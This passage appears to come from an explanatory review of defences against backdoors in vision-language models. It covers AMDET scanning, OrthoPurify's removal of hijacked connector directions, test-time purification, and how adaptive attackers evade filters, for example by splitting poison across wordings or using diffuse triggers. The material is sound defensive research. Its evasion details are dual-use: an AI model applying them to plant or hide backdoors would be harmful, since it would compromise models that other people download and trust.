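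To use AMDET, a defender needs the model's weights, an official version to compare with and about 4,000 sentences, but not the original training data. A scan takes five to six minutes on one graphics card. In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET found 88.9% of the backdoors on average, and 91.9% of its alarms were correct.

That accuracy would be much less useful where backdoors are rare. The published figures for CLIP imply that the scanner flags about 13% of clean models. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, scanning 10,000 would produce about 92 correct alarms and 1,320 false ones. A flagged model would therefore need further investigation before anyone could call it compromised.

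The method also doesn't cover visually instruction-tuned models. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's vision encoder and discard its text encoder. Wang and colleagues did not test image triggers or models that generate answers.

### Removing hijacked directions

Yang and colleagues designed OrthoPurify, which repairs a backdoored connector without finding the trigger. The defender needs the suspect connector, the public weights it was tuned from, and a few clean examples.

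The method compares the suspect's tuning with a short piece of clean tuning:

1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect weights. The result, $\Delta W$, contains everything that tuning changed, including the backdoor.
2. Tune a copy of the public connector on the clean examples for 2 to 16 steps, and calculate its change in the same way.
3. Find the five main input directions of each change.
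4. Measure the angles between the two sets of directions. An angle near 0° means that both connectors learned to use that direction, and one near 90° means that only the suspect did.
5. Treat every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked and remove it from $\Delta W$.

If the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

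Suppose the connector receives vectors of only three numbers. Clean tuning mainly changes how it uses the first and second, and poisoned tuning mainly changes how it uses the first and third. The angles are then 0° and 90°, and the third number is the hijacked direction. If a trigger adds 4 to the third number, the repaired tuning no longer responds to the change but keeps everything it learned about the other two. The public weights still process all three numbers as they did before tuning.

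The reasoning depends on the encoder being frozen. Because tuning can't alter the encoder or the language model, the whole backdoor must be in $\Delta W$. The encoder gives a triggered picture the same vectors as it did before the attack, so the trigger can produce the attacker's answer only if the connector now handles those vectors differently. If the encoder was already compromised when the developer downloaded it, however, $\Delta W$ may contain no backdoor to remove.

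Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5 for all six attacks they tried. Most angles were below 30°, but one direction was more than 70° from anything clean tuning had used. Removing the hijacked directions reduced attack success to about 0%. Keeping only those directions restored little of the attack, so the backdoor also depends on what the connector learned for its normal task.

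The components of $\Delta W$ were nearly the same size with and without a backdoor. This may be why removing the largest ones, as *ProjLens* did, worked poorly for one of its triggers. Comparing the components' directions is a better way to find what is unusual about the suspect model.

Two steps of clean tuning were enough to identify almost the same hijacked directions as a fully trained clean connector, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Yang and colleagues explain that the first few steps show the main directions in which clean tuning moves the weights, and later steps mostly move them further in those directions. The clean examples presumably have to resemble the data for the suspect's task, because otherwise directions that the suspect learned legitimately could look hijacked.

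The method reduced attack success to near zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL while preserving performance on clean inputs. It left at most 17% of the squared strength of the hijacked directions, compared with at least 93% after the other repairs tested. The experiments deliberately used poisoning rates high enough to produce strong backdoors, so the results are convincing for such attacks but provide less evidence about weak ones.

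A different repair exists for multimodal diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several rounds instead of one word after another. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) hide the image vectors that most influence a backdoored model's first predictions, have the model answer its training questions again, and then tune it on the new answers. The triggered pictures stay in the data with normal answers, so the model learns to ignore the trigger, which ordinary clean tuning can't teach. Attack success fell from over 90% to typically under 5%.

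### Defences at the moment of use

A defender who can't change the model can still treat each picture before or while the model processes it. Rong and colleagues tested one such method, ZIP, which tries to remove any trigger by denoising the picture. It reduced attack success in LLaVA's captions from 82.8% to 6.6%, but on science questions the attack still succeeded 66.5% of the time. Denoising evidently also removed information that the model needed, since CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, fell from 71.0 to 36.9 and accuracy on the science questions fell from 91.7% to 80.0%.

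Attention purification is meant to be more selective. According to Li and colleagues, PurMM suppresses image vectors that receive abnormal attention. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* proposes a defence at the same stage. These methods rely on much the same signal as BYE, but they need no training data and leave most of the image unchanged.

A model may be able to tolerate this. When Wan and colleagues hid the 45% of image vectors with the most influence, their diffusion models kept 89% to 91% of their clean score on MMMU. LLaVA writes word by word, unlike diffusion models, so the figure may not carry over to it.

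Suppressing a few image vectors should work best against a small patch. It has no obvious target if the trigger is in the question or spread thinly over the whole picture. Yang and colleagues also point out that defences applied while the model is in use add work to every query and leave the backdoor in the weights. Anyone who later runs the model without the defence is exposed again.

### Attackers who know the defence

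A defence that works on existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. Li and colleagues tested this most thoroughly, giving the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard and letting them vary the wording of the poisoned texts, alter the pictures to look normal among their neighbours, or do both.

With new wording, MP-Nav still succeeded about 95% of the time without the filter, and TraceGuard still found every poisoned example. Altering the pictures reduced the share of poisoned examples found to 75–80%, but the attack then succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. This supports the idea behind TraceGuard, since the attacker could hide the pattern only by making the attack far less effective.

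The same idea failed for an attack on image retrieval that combines a trigger word with altered pictures. When the attacker divided the poison between two wordings, TraceGuard found only 12.7% of it. This version of the attack succeeded 33.9% of the time without the filter and 16.5% with it. The original version succeeded 1.6% of the time after filtering. Results varied a lot between training runs, and with eight wordings the average success rate was higher after filtering than before.

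Wang and colleagues let the attacker add a penalty for the similar token vectors that AMDET looks for. AMDET still found 97.1% of those backdoors, and the attack still worked 97.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the attacker tried to evade only one of AMDET's signals and did not target its check of the surrounding loss.

Rong and colleagues scattered several patches over each picture to divide the model's attention. BYE found 88.6% of the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time after filtering. About a fifth of the examples BYE deleted were clean, compared with about 1% in the default test. Rong and colleagues did not test a trigger with no particular location, which is a more obvious way to evade BYE. In *BackdoorVLM*, one such trigger, a faint second picture, worked well on LLaVA at a tenth of the poisoning rate used to test BYE.

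Fang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the defense. The hardest attacker for OrthoPurify to stop would be one who controls the training, as its threat model already allows, and tries to keep the connector's main directions close to those of clean tuning.

### Attacks without a tested defence

The table shows which types of attack on vision-language models the researchers used to test the four defences that clean the data, the tuning or the connector.

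| Type of attack | BYE | TraceGuard | Cross-view loss | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch in the image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faint second picture over the whole image | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger with parts in image and text | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary object or mistaken question | No | Yes | No | No |
| True answer to a hidden question | No | No | No | No |
| Backdoor in a downloaded encoder | No | No | No | No |

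Every defence covers attacks that use a small image patch as the trigger, which are among the weakest when the encoder is frozen and the attacker has few examples. A single word in the instruction is a far more effective trigger, but BYE is unlikely to detect one because it measures only attention to the image.

BYE's default test is also easy because a tenth of the training examples have exactly the same answer, which has nothing to do with the question. In the science dataset, the correct answers are single letters, so a search for repeated answers would find all the poison without a model. The filter would be more valuable against varied, plausible answers like those of *Phantasia*, but Rong and colleagues did not test any such answers.

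TraceGuard comes closest to testing the attacks that a careful data-level attacker would choose. Li and colleagues used the poisoning rates from the original papers, which included both small and large amounts of poison, and tested both BadSem and Shadowcast. But their filter works only if its encoder can detect some relationship between examples, and the results on BadCLIP++ show how easily this can fail when the dataset changes.

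Data filters can't detect a backdoor in a compromised encoder, because the developer's tuning data can be clean. Nor can they detect a text backdoor that was already in the language model and is activated by a picture. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against triggers based on input length, as used in *MetaBackdoor*.
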